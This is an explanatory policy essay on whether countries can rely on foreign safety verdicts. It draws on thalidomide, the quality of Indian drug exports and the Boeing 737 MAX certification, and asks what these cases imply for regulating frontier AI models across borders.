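# Who bears the harm from a lax safety verdict in drugs, aircraft and AI

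## Why would one country accept another's safety verdict?

Before a company can sell a new medicine or deliver a new airliner, a public authority has to reach a safety verdict, which is a finding that the product is safe enough. Few states have the staff to reach every such verdict from scratch, and many see little point in repeating work that a capable foreign agency has already done. So regulators accept foreign approvals of drugs and aircraft designs after a short check or none at all. The state whose authority gives the verdict is the approving state, and a state that accepts the verdict in place of its own full assessment is the relying state.

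A state that relies on another's verdict risks accepting a lax one, meaning an approval at a level of risk that the people exposed would have refused had they known about it. A common reassurance is that the approving state would also suffer from its own mistake, a condition called shared exposure. Its patients take the drug, its passengers board the aircraft, and its airlines lose money if the aircraft proves dangerous. Shared exposure may not hold for the most capable AI models, because a catastrophe involving one of them could mostly harm people in other countries.

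### What a verdict establishes

Medicines need a verdict because their users "are not usually in a position to judge their quality", according to WHO's *Good regulatory practices in the regulation of medical products*. The regulator reads the company's trial results and manufacturing data and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Each approval covers one product, with a particular composition and form, for particular uses. It is a judgement about patients in general, and the regulator usually expects the drug to harm some of them.

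Factory inspectors check whether a plant follows good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines cleanly and consistently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses their reports to help determine whether a facility is making high-quality drugs. A clean report doesn't show whether the drug works, so a country can accept foreign inspections and still insist on approving every drug itself.

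For aircraft, the central document is the type certificate. ICAO's *Annex 8 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022), the airworthiness standards of the UN's aviation agency, defines it as a document that describes a design and certifies that the design meets the issuing state's airworthiness requirements. That state's authority examines drawings and reports and requires whatever inspections, ground tests and flight tests it thinks necessary. It must also withhold approval if it knows or suspects that the aircraft has a dangerous feature that the written requirements don't guard against. The type certificate covers only the design, and each aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness.

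### Who answers for an aircraft

Two states share the work of certifying an aircraft. The state of design, which has jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the design, issues the type certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for Boeing on behalf of the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it for Airbus on behalf of EU members. The state of registry, where the aircraft is registered, issues the certificate of airworthiness or validates another state's, and oversees the aircraft for as long as it is registered there. ICAO describes the two roles as "separate functions and duties, and two independent responsibilities".

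A state that accepts another's type certificate is trusting that state to keep watching the design, as well as trusting its original decision. When a state first registers an aircraft type it did not design, it must notify the state of design, which from then on must send it all mandatory safety information, such as required modifications, inspections and new operating limits. The state of registry either adopts this information directly or assesses it and takes appropriate action. For larger aircraft, it must also ensure that fault reports reach the organisation responsible for the design. If the state of design suspends the type certificate, it must immediately notify other states and give the cause. States of registry depend on technical information from the design side to oversee their fleets at all, according to a paper for ICAO's Assembly (ICAO, 2022).

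International law leaves states considerable choice about how far to trust each other's safety verdicts. The 1944 Chicago Convention obliges them to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness for aircraft flying in from abroad, provided the certificates meet agreed minimum standards. Those standards do not include the rules on issuing type certificates. A state that registers a foreign-built aircraft needs "satisfactory evidence" that it complies, and may treat an earlier foreign certificate as all or part of that evidence. Koenig and Krisher (2019), in *European, Canadian regulators to do own review of Boeing jet*, reported that in practice regulators around the world had almost always accepted the decision of the country that built the plane.

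### Recognition, reliance and validation

Regulators use "reliance" as the broad term. In the definition that Sillo (2024) presented for the World Health Organization (WHO), an authority relies on assessments from elsewhere when it "takes into account and gives significant weight to" them. Reliance arrangements differ in whether the trust is mutual and in how much checking the relying authority still does.

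Mutual recognition is an agreement under which states accept some of each other's safety findings. The EU and the United States have one for drug factories, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains its terms in *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). Since November 2017 EU inspectors have not repeated FDA inspections of plants making most human medicines, and the EU expects FDA not to repeat inspections by national inspectorates that FDA has recognised. Importers into the EU can also skip retesting batches that a US plant has already tested. The agreement still does not apply to human vaccines or medicines derived from blood plasma. It covers inspections, so each side continues to approve drugs for itself. EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)* describes such deals as trade agreements, so market access is part of their purpose.

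The aviation counterpart is the FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, under which each authority gives the other's certification the same validity as its own. The exporting authority's approval is enough for minor design changes, standard items of equipment and most repair designs, so the importing authority receives no application and issues no approval of its own.

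Reliance can also be one-way. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) can accept an imported aircraft type if EASA or the authority of a recognised country has certified it, as CASA's *Type acceptance certificate* explains. Aircraft of that type then become eligible for Australian certificates of airworthiness. CASA's *Type Certificates for Imported Aircraft* (2022) describes these "automatic acceptance procedures" and a separate route for types that fall outside them. The rule does not require the other country to accept Australian designs.

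The British drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has run a one-sided scheme called the *International Recognition Procedure* since January 2024. It lets a company apply on the strength of an approval from Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Singapore, Japan, the United States or the European authorities. The timetable is 60 or 110 days, compared with 210 for a national application. The foreign regulator must have done a full review of its own. Without that rule, a single assessment could pass through a string of agencies, each relying on the one before, and look like the agreement of several.

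Validation is a shorter check by the importing authority, which then issues its own approval. The British scheme is in effect both validation and one-sided reliance, because MHRA carries out a "targeted assessment" before deciding. MHRA uses the longer timetable when the foreign verdict is more likely to be unreliable, for instance if the drug contains the first active substance in its class, if the main trials had no comparison group, or if the foreign approval was itself conditional.

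FAA and EASA distinguish two depths of validation:

- In streamlined validation, the importing authority does no technical work. It accepts a statement that the design meets its requirements and issues its certificate within 15 working days for a design change, or 20 for a type certificate.
- In technical validation, it draws up a work plan and examines selected matters, typically because the design involves new technology, a novel use of existing technology or an unfamiliar way of showing compliance.

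Even the deeper check is limited to agreed criteria. If the importing authority's plan goes beyond them, the exporting authority is supposed to challenge the extra items. Entirely new aircraft types always go through the fuller process at EASA, according to Sofema (2026), an aviation training firm.

### Grounds for trusting a foreign verdict

Official guidance tends to begin with the work that reliance saves. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends reliance to make the best use of scarce resources and expertise. National staff can then concentrate on what no foreign agency can do for them, such as monitoring products in use and overseeing local manufacturers and distributors. IMDRF (2026), the forum of medical device regulators, makes the same case for devices. Saving work is a reason to want to rely on another state, but a country also needs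 grounds for believing that state's verdict, and five have been offered.

Shared exposure gives a country some reason to accept another's verdict even without a formal agreement. If the approving state's own population uses the product, its regulator has a reason to be careful that does not depend on goodwill towards foreigners. But the same state often has a commercial stake in the product as well, which gives the regulator a reason to be lenient. When Canada and the EU announced their own reviews after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the aeronautics professor John Hansman told Koenig and Krisher that these would reassure the public because outsiders are seen as having no vested interest in the plane. On that view, a verdict is more credible when the country issuing it has less of a stake in the product.

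Of the reasons to accept another country's verdict, the tested competence of its regulator has the most extensive procedures behind it. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* records that FDA has completed capability assessments of the human-drug authorities of all 27 EU countries. In aviation, Almond's *After the Max* describes how the FAA began auditing foreign governments in the 1990s on eight elements of oversight, including legislation, staff qualifications and surveillance, and how ICAO then built a similar programme. Such audits examine the system that produces verdicts, and a good system can still produce a bad verdict. In the spring of 2019, while the 737 MAX was grounded, ICAO scored the United States at about 97 percent on implementing airworthiness standards, against a global average below 80. FAA and EASA also audit samples of each other's approvals every year,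 though mainly to check whether the other followed the agreed procedures.

Access to data lets the relying country see the reasoning behind a verdict as well as the result. MHRA's supplementary guidance requires the company to supply the foreign regulator's complete assessment, with only personal information redacted. The foreign regulator has no obligation to MHRA. FAA and EASA each keep the right to information about designs the other has approved, including designs it accepts without review.

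Reciprocity gives each country a reason to trust the other's safety verdicts, because each has something to lose. European airlines fly Boeing jets and American airlines fly Airbus jets, so an authority that passes bad designs risks its own manufacturers' easy acceptance abroad. This reason is strong between two large producers but weak for a country that only imports, because it has little acceptance to withhold in return.

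The last reason is that a country can still refuse or withdraw its acceptance. MHRA can reject an application if it finds the evidence too thin. The EU and FDA each reserve the right to inspect in the other's territory at any time. A country that issued its own type certificate on the basis of a foreign one can suspend its certificate, and ICAO's rules then require it to notify the state of design. However, a country usually learns that it should withdraw acceptance only after an accident or a run of injuries.

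### What a verdict on an AI model would cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that the model must be capable enough to pose risks to public safety.

A safety verdict on such a model would be a public authority's finding that it is safe enough to release or to develop further. Much of the evidence would come from testing the model's capabilities and behaviour before release. Testers would check, for example, whether the model could give real help to someone designing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, whether its safeguards hold up against people trying to defeat them, and whether it stays within its instructions when it acts on its own. The authority would probably also have to examine the developer's security,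 since a thief who copies the model can use it without the safeguards. The verdict might have to come earlier than it does for a drug, because some of these dangers can arise while the developer is still training the model or using it in-house.

Proposals for regulating AI already use aviation as a model. Trager and colleagues suggest an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than firms, for meeting common oversight standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. Each state would regulate its own developers, so every member would rely on the other members' safety verdicts.

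### The argument in five steps

The case against extending such reliance to frontier AI runs as follows.

1. The approving state's own people are exposed to the product that it approves.
2. That exposure makes its regulator careful.
3. Other states can therefore rely on its verdict.
4. The harm from a frontier AI model crosses borders.
5. So the ground for relying on another state's verdict is gone.

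Step 2 is a claim about how regulators behave, so only evidence can settle it. Step 4 has considerable support. Trager and colleagues point out that people anywhere can use many models online, that others may copy a model against its creator's wishes, and that someone could release an AI-designed pathogen far from where it was designed. Economists would call this a cross-border externality, meaning harm from one state's decision that falls on people in other states.

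But exported drugs and aircraft also carry their risks abroad, so step 4 must mean more than that foreigners can get hurt. Step 4 also doesn't cancel step 1, because a disaster that crosses borders may still strike at home. Whether fear of a disaster at home is enough protection depends on each state's risk threshold, the highest probability of disaster at which it would still approve.

The inference to step 5 also assumes that shared exposure was the main ground for reliance, a premise missing from the list. If states have mostly relied on tested competence, access to data, reciprocity and the power to withdraw, then losing shared exposure would weaken the case for trust without ending it. The question would then be whether those other supports can be built for AI. The transatlantic aircraft procedures give some support to this view. FAA and EASA say the procedures are based on continuous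 communication and "mutual confidence" in each other's technical competence, and their statement of principles contains nothing about whose passengers would be on board. This is modest evidence, because the two authorities' citizens fly on the same aircraft every day, and the authorities may never have needed to write down that shared exposure mattered.

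## Who was harmed when drug regulators failed?

The argument's first premise is that a state's own people are exposed to the products it approves. Medicines are a good test of this because investigators have often established where a dangerous drug's victims lived. West Germany, where thalidomide first went on sale, had more victims than any other country. But some drugs exported from India harmed only foreigners, and after a series of poisonings the Indian government gave foreign customers a safeguard that it did not give Indians.

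### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 without testing it on pregnant women. Doctors found that it also relieved morning sickness. The British firm Distillers started selling it in April 1958, according to The Conversation, and companies eventually marketed it in 46 countries. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that over 10,000 children were born with severe malformations and that up to 40 percent of the worst affected died in infancy. In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently confirmed the cause, and companies began withdrawing the drug that November.

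Thalidomide harmed more children in West Germany than in any other country. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021) puts the number there at about 5,000, many of whom died young, out of at least 10,000 worldwide. Other counts put the West German number nearer 2,500. Most survivors live in Germany, followed by Britain, according to *Proceedings of the International Symposium on Thalidomide Embryopathy in Tokyo, 2015* (Hinoshita, 2017).

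Step 1 holds for thalidomide, but step 2, that exposure makes a regulator careful, does not. According to Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, West Germany had no effective drug laws or regulatory oversight, and its government was friendly to an industry that symbolized national recovery. The state therefore hardly gave a safety verdict at all. A population's exposure can make an authority careful only if that authority has the job of checking and some idea of what to look for.

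The United States did not approve thalidomide. FDA received an application on 12 September 1960, when British patients had already been taking the drug for more than two years. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was concerned about reports of nerve damage and about the effects in pregnancy, and she withheld approval despite pressure to grant it. Her refusal prevented sales but not clinical trials. Nearly 20,000 Americans took the drug, 624 of them while pregnant, according to FDA figures in Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*. FDA officially counted 17 affected American children. Nine of their mothers had taken samples from American companies, and the other eight said they got the drug abroad. The true number of affected children is probably higher, because FDA did not try to trace every case.

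Kelsey had evidence partly because other countries had sold thalidomide first, and the reports of nerve damage came from people already taking it. India benefited more directly from foreign experience. Its government cancelled an importer's licence in 1962 because of toxic effects recorded in other countries, according to *A history of thalidomide in India*. East German experts also rejected the drug, which protected most people there, but tablets smuggled in from West Germany injured between 12 and 80 children.

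In Japan, Dai-Nippon made thalidomide by its own process, independently of Grünenthal, and kept selling it until September 1962, ten months after withdrawals began in Europe. Japan has 309 recognised victims. Ryoji Kayamori, a Japanese specialist who spoke at the Tokyo symposium, thought that a prompt withdrawal might have spared 50 or more of them.

Harm at home did make regulators more careful. Britain set up its Committee on the Safety of Drugs because of thalidomide, and the United States strengthened the FDA, as *The History of Thalidomide* recounts. This gives some support to step 2, but the changes came too late to protect the patients whose injuries prompted them.

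### Indian medicines at home and in Africa

India is a leading exporter of generic medicines, and people in the industry have long suspected that some Indian firms send their worst products to countries with weak regulators. *Poor Quality Drugs and Global Trade* (Bate, Jin and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 1,470 samples of two common antibiotics and two tuberculosis drugs, all labelled as made in India. Between 2009 and 2012, local shoppers bought 956 of the samples in five Indian cities, 430 in African cities and 84 in Brazil, China, Russia, Thailand and Turkey. They went to ordinary pharmacies, said that a relative needed the drug, and bought whichever brand the pharmacist suggested.

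The researchers used thin-layer chromatography, a cheap test that needs little equipment. A technician puts a drop of the dissolved tablet on a coated plate beside a drop of the genuine drug, and a solvent carries both along the plate. The distance a spot travels identifies the substance, and the spot's intensity indicates the amount. A sample failed if it had less than 80 percent of the correct active ingredient. This standard is lenient, because a tablet can meet it and still dissolve badly or contain impurities.

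Even so, 10.9 percent of the samples failed. About 7 percent contained too little active ingredient, which the researchers called substandard, and 3.9 percent contained none, which they called falsified. The failure rate was 9.0 percent in India, 16.3 percent in Africa and 4.8 percent in the other five countries.

To check whether the gap between Africa and India arose because African pharmacies stocked worse brands, Bate and colleagues compared samples of the same drug that carried the same manufacturer's name. The gap widened from 6.5 percentage points to 8.5.

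The picture changes once the samples are split by registration, that is, by whether the country of sale had approved the product.

| Where shoppers bought the drug | Registered: share that passed | Not registered: share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| India | 94.2% of 841 samples | 67.8% of 115 samples |
| Africa | 91.9% of 347 samples | 49.4% of 83 samples |
| Five other countries | 94.4% of 72 samples | 100% of 12 samples |

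Registered products passed at similar rates in every region, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Unregistered products accounted for nearly all of the gap. When the drug and manufacturer were the same, an unregistered sample was 18.5 percentage points less likely to pass in Africa than in India, and most of the African failures were underdosed tablets. Unregistered products also made up 19 percent of the samples shoppers collected in Africa, compared with 12 percent in India.

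In these results, whether an authority in the country of sale had reached a verdict on a product seems to have mattered more than whether the patient was Indian or African. African patients who bought registered products did about as well as Indian patients, while Indians who bought unregistered products had roughly a one in three chance of getting a bad one. The pattern is therefore not simply one of Indian regulators protecting Indians and neglecting Africans. Registration may not be the cause, however, because firms that pay to register a drug have more to lose from a scandal and may be better firms to begin with.

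A "made in India" label also doesn't prove where a tablet came from. Manufacturers confirmed that eight of the samples were counterfeits made in or shipped from China. Leaving them out hardly changed the results, but there could have been other counterfeits. Bate and colleagues argue that counterfeiters are unlikely to have made the underdosed tablets. The penalty for counterfeiting is usually the same whatever the dose, so a counterfeiter has little reason to pay for any active ingredient, and all eight known counterfeits contained none. If they are right, the underdosed tablets probably came from the firms on the label, or from middlemen who handled their exports. This inference from incentives is plausible, but it doesn't establish who was responsible in any particular case.

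Poor storage is a weaker rival explanation. The Indian cities in the sample had average highs above 30°C for more than nine months a year, against about three in the African cities, so heat should have spoiled more tablets in India. VoxEU's *Drug quality and global trade* reports a different objection from a consultant to the Indian generics industry. Manufacturers may sell to wholesalers who choose the destination, in which case nobody at the factory intended a bad batch for Africa. The researchers replied that a firm that sells poor drugs to middlemen without asking where they end up is still responsible for them. Intent hardly matters to the question of who was exposed, because the worst tablets ended up where nobody was checking in either case.

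Drugs approved by a strict regulator were much less likely to fail quality tests, wherever people bought them. In *Anti-infective medicine quality*, Bate, Mooney and colleagues (2012) ran the same kind of test on 2,652 samples. In African cities, 4 of 239 products approved by a strict authority such as FDA failed (1.7 percent), compared with 18.4 percent of products that neither a strict authority nor WHO had approved. Nearly all the strictly approved products came from factories in Europe or the United States, so although the result looks encouraging for states that rely on another country's regulator, it can't separate the effect of shared exposure from that of better factories and closer inspection.

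### Contaminated cough syrup

Contaminated syrup kills within days, and its victims are easier to count than those of tablets with too little antibiotic, which do harm slowly and often unnoticed. Cough and paracetamol syrups need a solvent, usually glycerine or propylene glycol. If a manufacturer uses a cheap industrial grade instead of pharmaceutical grade, the syrup may contain diethylene glycol or ethylene glycol, which cause kidney failure.

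In The Gambia, doctors saw a sudden rise in kidney injury among children between June and September 2022. WHO linked at least 66 deaths to syrups from the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals, and Gambian authorities later put the number at 69. Laboratory tests for WHO found diethylene glycol in the syrups at concentrations between 1 and 21 percent, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Gambia Mandates Pre-shipment Quality Testing for All Medicines Exported from India* (2023). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention investigated at The Gambia's request and concluded that the evidence "strongly suggests" that imported medicines caused the outbreak. The Indian government disagreed, saying its own tests of retained samples from the same batches found no contamination. India's health ministry also said that Maiden was licensed to make these syrups only for export and had sent them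 only to The Gambia. If so, people in India were not exposed to these syrups.

At the end of 2022, Uzbekistan reported that 18 children had died from a syrup made by another Indian company, Marion Biotech. The death toll later rose to 68.

Until 1 June 2023, India let companies export cough syrup without submitting paperwork to show that it met the limits on the two toxins. From that date, each exporter needed a certificate of analysis from a designated government laboratory (Taylor, 2023, *Asia-Pacific Roundup*). The rule did not apply to syrup sold in India. In an interview for *Is India doing enough to clean up its pharma industry?* (Krishnan, 2023), the public health activist Dinesh Thakur called it "remarkable" that companies had to test their exports but could sell substandard drugs at home.

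The Gambia did not rely on the new Indian certificates. From 1 July 2023 it required every shipment of medicine from India, not only syrup, to carry a clean report from Quntrol Laboratories, a private inspection company its regulator had appointed. Quntrol samples the goods before they leave India and sends the samples to laboratories the Gambian regulator has approved. Importers cannot clear a shipment through customs without the report. Even a small state with little testing capacity could therefore arrange a check that did not depend on the exporting government.

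In 2025 a contaminated syrup sold as Coldrif killed more than 20 children in India, most of them in the state of Madhya Pradesh. The federal health ministry said its samples contained no toxic contaminants, but Tamil Nadu's drug authority ran its own tests and found an industrial solvent (Abrol, John and Singh, 2026, *The quality challenge for generic medicines in India*). Syrup had also killed children in Kashmir some years earlier. India has since adopted tougher manufacturing standards for all drugs, whether sold at home or exported, but the government has repeatedly extended the deadline for small and medium-sized firms. As of March 2026, factories that did not meet the new standards were still operating alongside those that did.

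Judged by the rules alone, the threat of lost trade protected foreigners better than exposure at home protected Indians. Within months of the foreign deaths, India required a government test for exported syrup, while the earlier deaths in Kashmir had led to no equivalent test for syrup sold at home. Krishnan describes the export rule as a response to quality concerns in foreign markets, and exports brought in more than half the revenue of India's roughly $50 billion drug industry. An importing country can refuse a shipment, but the families of Indian patients have no comparable power. However, the export rule covers only syrup, and a fall in poisonings would be stronger evidence of protection than the rule itself.

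The tablet study seems to point the other way, since unregistered drugs were better in India than in Africa. Abrol and colleagues' account fits both findings. After 2002, India's large drug companies focused their own production on the strictly regulated American and European markets. They increasingly paid small contractors to make drugs for India and for weakly regulated countries abroad, and the same factory may legally work to different standards for different customers. Only 120 of the 288 manufacturing units in a 2017 WHO survey had their own testing laboratory. On this account, the risk of harm depends mainly on whether buyers can detect and punish bad quality, which many Indian patients, like Gambians, cannot do.

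### Drugs made only for export

Indian firms have also exported opioid pills that no country had approved. In February 2025 the BBC reported that one of them, Aveo Pharmaceuticals, was making tablets that combined tapentadol, a strong opioid, with carisoprodol, an addictive muscle relaxant, and shipping them to West Africa. Ghana's drug regulator had registered neither ingredient and had never received an application to import the mixture, according to its *FDA Responds to BBC Africa Eye Investigation* (2025). In December 2023 Ghanaian officials found hundreds of cartons of such pills in a container that the shippers had declared as bound for Niger.

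Ghana's regulator inspected Aveo in April 2024, gave it a certificate of good manufacturing practice that September, and suspended the certificate after the BBC's report. The inspectors may well have judged the factory correctly, but a factory certificate doesn't show which medicines the plant will make or who will take them.

India banned the export of the combination in February 2025. Its drug regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), said it was withdrawing export clearances for tapentadol combinations that the importing country had not approved. But most of the trade was in tablets of tapentadol alone, and those exports continued. An investigation by the news agency AFP, published in the newspaper Dawn in 2026, found that Indian firms were still sending millions of dollars' worth of high-strength tapentadol to West Africa every month. Nearly three quarters of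 the shipments since the ban were pills of 225 or 250 milligrams, strengths that no authority anywhere had approved. Exporters had labelled some of them "Harmless Medicines for Human Consumption".

In *Opioids without oversight*, Deep worked with the investigative group Bellingcat to trace more than 1,400 consignments between January 2023 and December 2025. Over 60 Indian suppliers had sent at least 321 million pills, worth about $130 million. A director of one supplier, PRG Pharma, held a majority stake in Maiden, the company that made the Gambian syrup.

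Nobody can say how many people these pills have killed. Sierra Leone's social welfare ministry says that users now mix tapentadol into kush, a street drug, and that more than 400 bodies were collected from the streets of Freetown over three months. Those deaths have several possible causes. The trade data do show that people in West Africa were exposed to stronger pills than Indian patients could normally obtain. Indian rules cap tapentadol tablets at 100 milligrams, or 200 for slow-release versions, unless the maker has special permission.

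India's rules should have stopped the trade. The health minister told parliament in March 2025 that a company could get an export clearance only if the importing country had approved the drug. Yet when Deep used India's freedom of information law to ask who had authorised the shipments, CDSCO replied that it had no record of clearing tapentadol exports by the three biggest suppliers. But its Ahmedabad and Bengaluru offices acknowledged issuing 51 export clearances for tapentadol in 2024, without naming the companies or the destinations. Thakur told Deep that CDSCO has no authority over drugs made for export. Those clearances suggest that it has some authority but did not use it consistently.

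The exporters mostly say the importing side is responsible. Syncom Formulations, the largest supplier, told Deep that it complied with all the rules and relied on importers' assurances about the law in their own countries. The Indian Drug Manufacturers' Association told AFP that a manufacturer who follows procedures is not responsible for what happens later in the supply chain. Officials in the exporting and importing countries could thus each leave the checking to the other. Officials in Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone said the pills were illegal there, but they had to find the pills at the border or on the street.

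### When exposure is shared

Even a correctly made thalidomide tablet could injure an unborn child, so every country that allowed the drug faced the same hazard. A regulator that approves such a product puts its own people at risk along with everyone else, provided that they use it too.

The syrup deaths were failures of factory oversight. Nobody had approved a medicine containing diethylene glycol, and a properly made syrup would not have poisoned anyone. Such faults affect particular batches, and a whole batch can go to one foreign buyer. An importing country can therefore be the only one to receive contaminated bottles, even if the exporting country uses the same product. The safety of inspection agreements, such as the one between the EU and the United States, thus depends on whether inspectors hold a plant to the same standard for all its customers. Indian practice shows that a plant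 can have different standards for different customers.

Indian authorities had not approved the exported tapentadol product and would not have allowed it at that strength at home, but they failed to control its export. No other country had relied on their verdict, so the case provides little evidence about the dangers of such reliance. It shows how a government behaved when almost none of the users were its own citizens, but one case can't establish that enforcement was weak for that reason, since it was also weak for syrup that Indian children took.

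People in the approving state share the exposure to a medicine when they take the same product, made to the same standard, at the same strength and for similar purposes. They don't share it when a firm makes a product only for export or keeps a lower standard for some customers. A familiar drug name or a well-known manufacturer can hide the difference. India, for example, allowed tapentadol at home, but much of what it sent to West Africa was tapentadol at doses its own patients could not normally buy.

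## Who was harmed by the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX?

A flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Only eight of the dead were American, although American passengers were as exposed to the flaw as anyone else who boarded the aircraft, because it had the same software wherever it flew. A drug company, by contrast, can make one batch for patients at home and a worse one for export.

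### A system that depended on one sensor

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 as the fourth generation of a jet that dated from the 1960s. Its larger, more efficient engines were mounted differently, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the aircraft needed MCAS to meet the rules on stability near a stall, but could fly and land safely without it.

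The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in ordinary flight. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could push the nose down again about five seconds after they stopped. The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor first and the repeated commands second among the aircraft's safety problems.

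Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then modified it to work at low speed as well. The change made a fairly mild system much more aggressive, according to the international Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and so could analyse it less rigorously.

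Boeing also expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it. US guidance assumes they will respond within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't report this to the FAA, and no rule required it to, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

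### How the FAA came to approve it

Boeing applied for approval in June 2012, and the FAA granted it in March 2017 by amending the 737's existing type certificate. US rules require the maker of a modified aircraft to show that the changed parts, and whatever they affect, are safe. Some unchanged parts can stay under older standards, so some of the requirements the MAX had to meet dated from 1967. The joint review concluded that the FAA had followed this process correctly. The process handled separate changes adequately, but not their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew.

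The FAA also left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, whom US law lets it authorise to approve work on its behalf. For the MAX, it delegated what the Joint Authorities Technical Review called "a high percentage" of approvals and findings of compliance. The panel criticised the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. It did not think the amount of delegation was dangerous in itself, and most aviation authorities delegate in this way. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the project. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who were doing the FAA's work.

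The FAA missed several chances to learn more about MCAS. Boeing mentioned the software to FAA officials at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but put more emphasis on the engines and other changes, according to Insurance Journal's (2020) account of a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general. In 2013 a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function. An internal email shows that the plan was meant to avoid extra certification and training requirements. When Boeing later changed the system, the FAA's flight-test staff heard about it but its certification engineers did not, Courthouse News reported from the same timeline.

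In 2016, a Boeing employee with delegated authority raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data but did not pass them on to the FAA. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system.

According to HSToday, the inspector general nevertheless found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, and blamed limitations in the FAA's guidance and procedures. A regulator can therefore reach a lax verdict without breaking its own rules. The approval was lax in the sense that few passengers would have accepted an aircraft that could crash because of one bad sensor. But the FAA never properly understood this danger, so it did not weigh it and decide that it was tolerable.

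Even if danger to its own citizens makes a regulator careful, concern for American passengers could not have made FAA engineers worry about a hazard they had not recognised. It might have led the agency to hire more specialists or delegate less of the work, but there is little sign that it did.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a newly fitted but faulty sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The captain reported some of the warnings he had seen but not that the crew had cut the power. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

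Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Ethiopian investigators reconstructed the flight in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022). Just after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees, while the right one read about 15. MCAS activated twice before the pilots cut the power to the stabiliser, so a third activation had no effect. But they could not move the stabiliser by hand, and both were pulling hard on the controls to keep the nose up. They apparently restored the power, and a fourth activation sent the aircraft into a dive.

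The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, accepted that MCAS had played a part but disputed other conclusions. It thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. It also objected that Boeing had given all operators information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash.

### The dead and the exposed

All 189 people aboard Lion Air 610 died. The *PK LQP Preliminary Report* lists the captain as Indian and one passenger as Italian. The airline told The Jakarta Post (2018) that they were the only foreigners, so the other 187 were Indonesian. Another 157 people died on Ethiopian 302. The best available breakdown by nationality is the airline's early list, published by the Associated Press (2019), which covers 150 of them.

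| Nationality | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 | Both flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 187 | 1 | 188 |
| Kenya | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Canada | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Ethiopia | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Italy | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| China | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| United States | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| France | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Egypt | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| India | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Other countries | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Not identified on the list | 0 | 7 | 7 |
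| Total | 189 | 157 | 346 |

Americans made up about 2 percent of the people killed in the two crashes, and Indonesians made up more than half. The countries that relied on the FAA through EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, also lost many more people than the United States did. According to the airline's list, at least 43 of those killed on the Ethiopian flight came from countries then in the EU. An Indonesian diver also died while searching for bodies from the first crash.

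American passengers were also at risk before the crashes. American airlines flew the MAX too, and when Canada grounded it, the Washington Post described the United States as the plane's last major user. American passengers kept boarding planes with the same flaw for more than four months after the Lion Air crash. Two accidents are too few to show who was most at risk, and a sensor could have failed on a flight from an American city instead.

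The risk may still have been lower in the United States. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the EU had banned it from its airspace between 2007 and 2016. American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years, according to the joint review. If American crews and mechanics were better able to cope with a bad design, the public the FAA serves was at less risk than foreign passengers on the same model.

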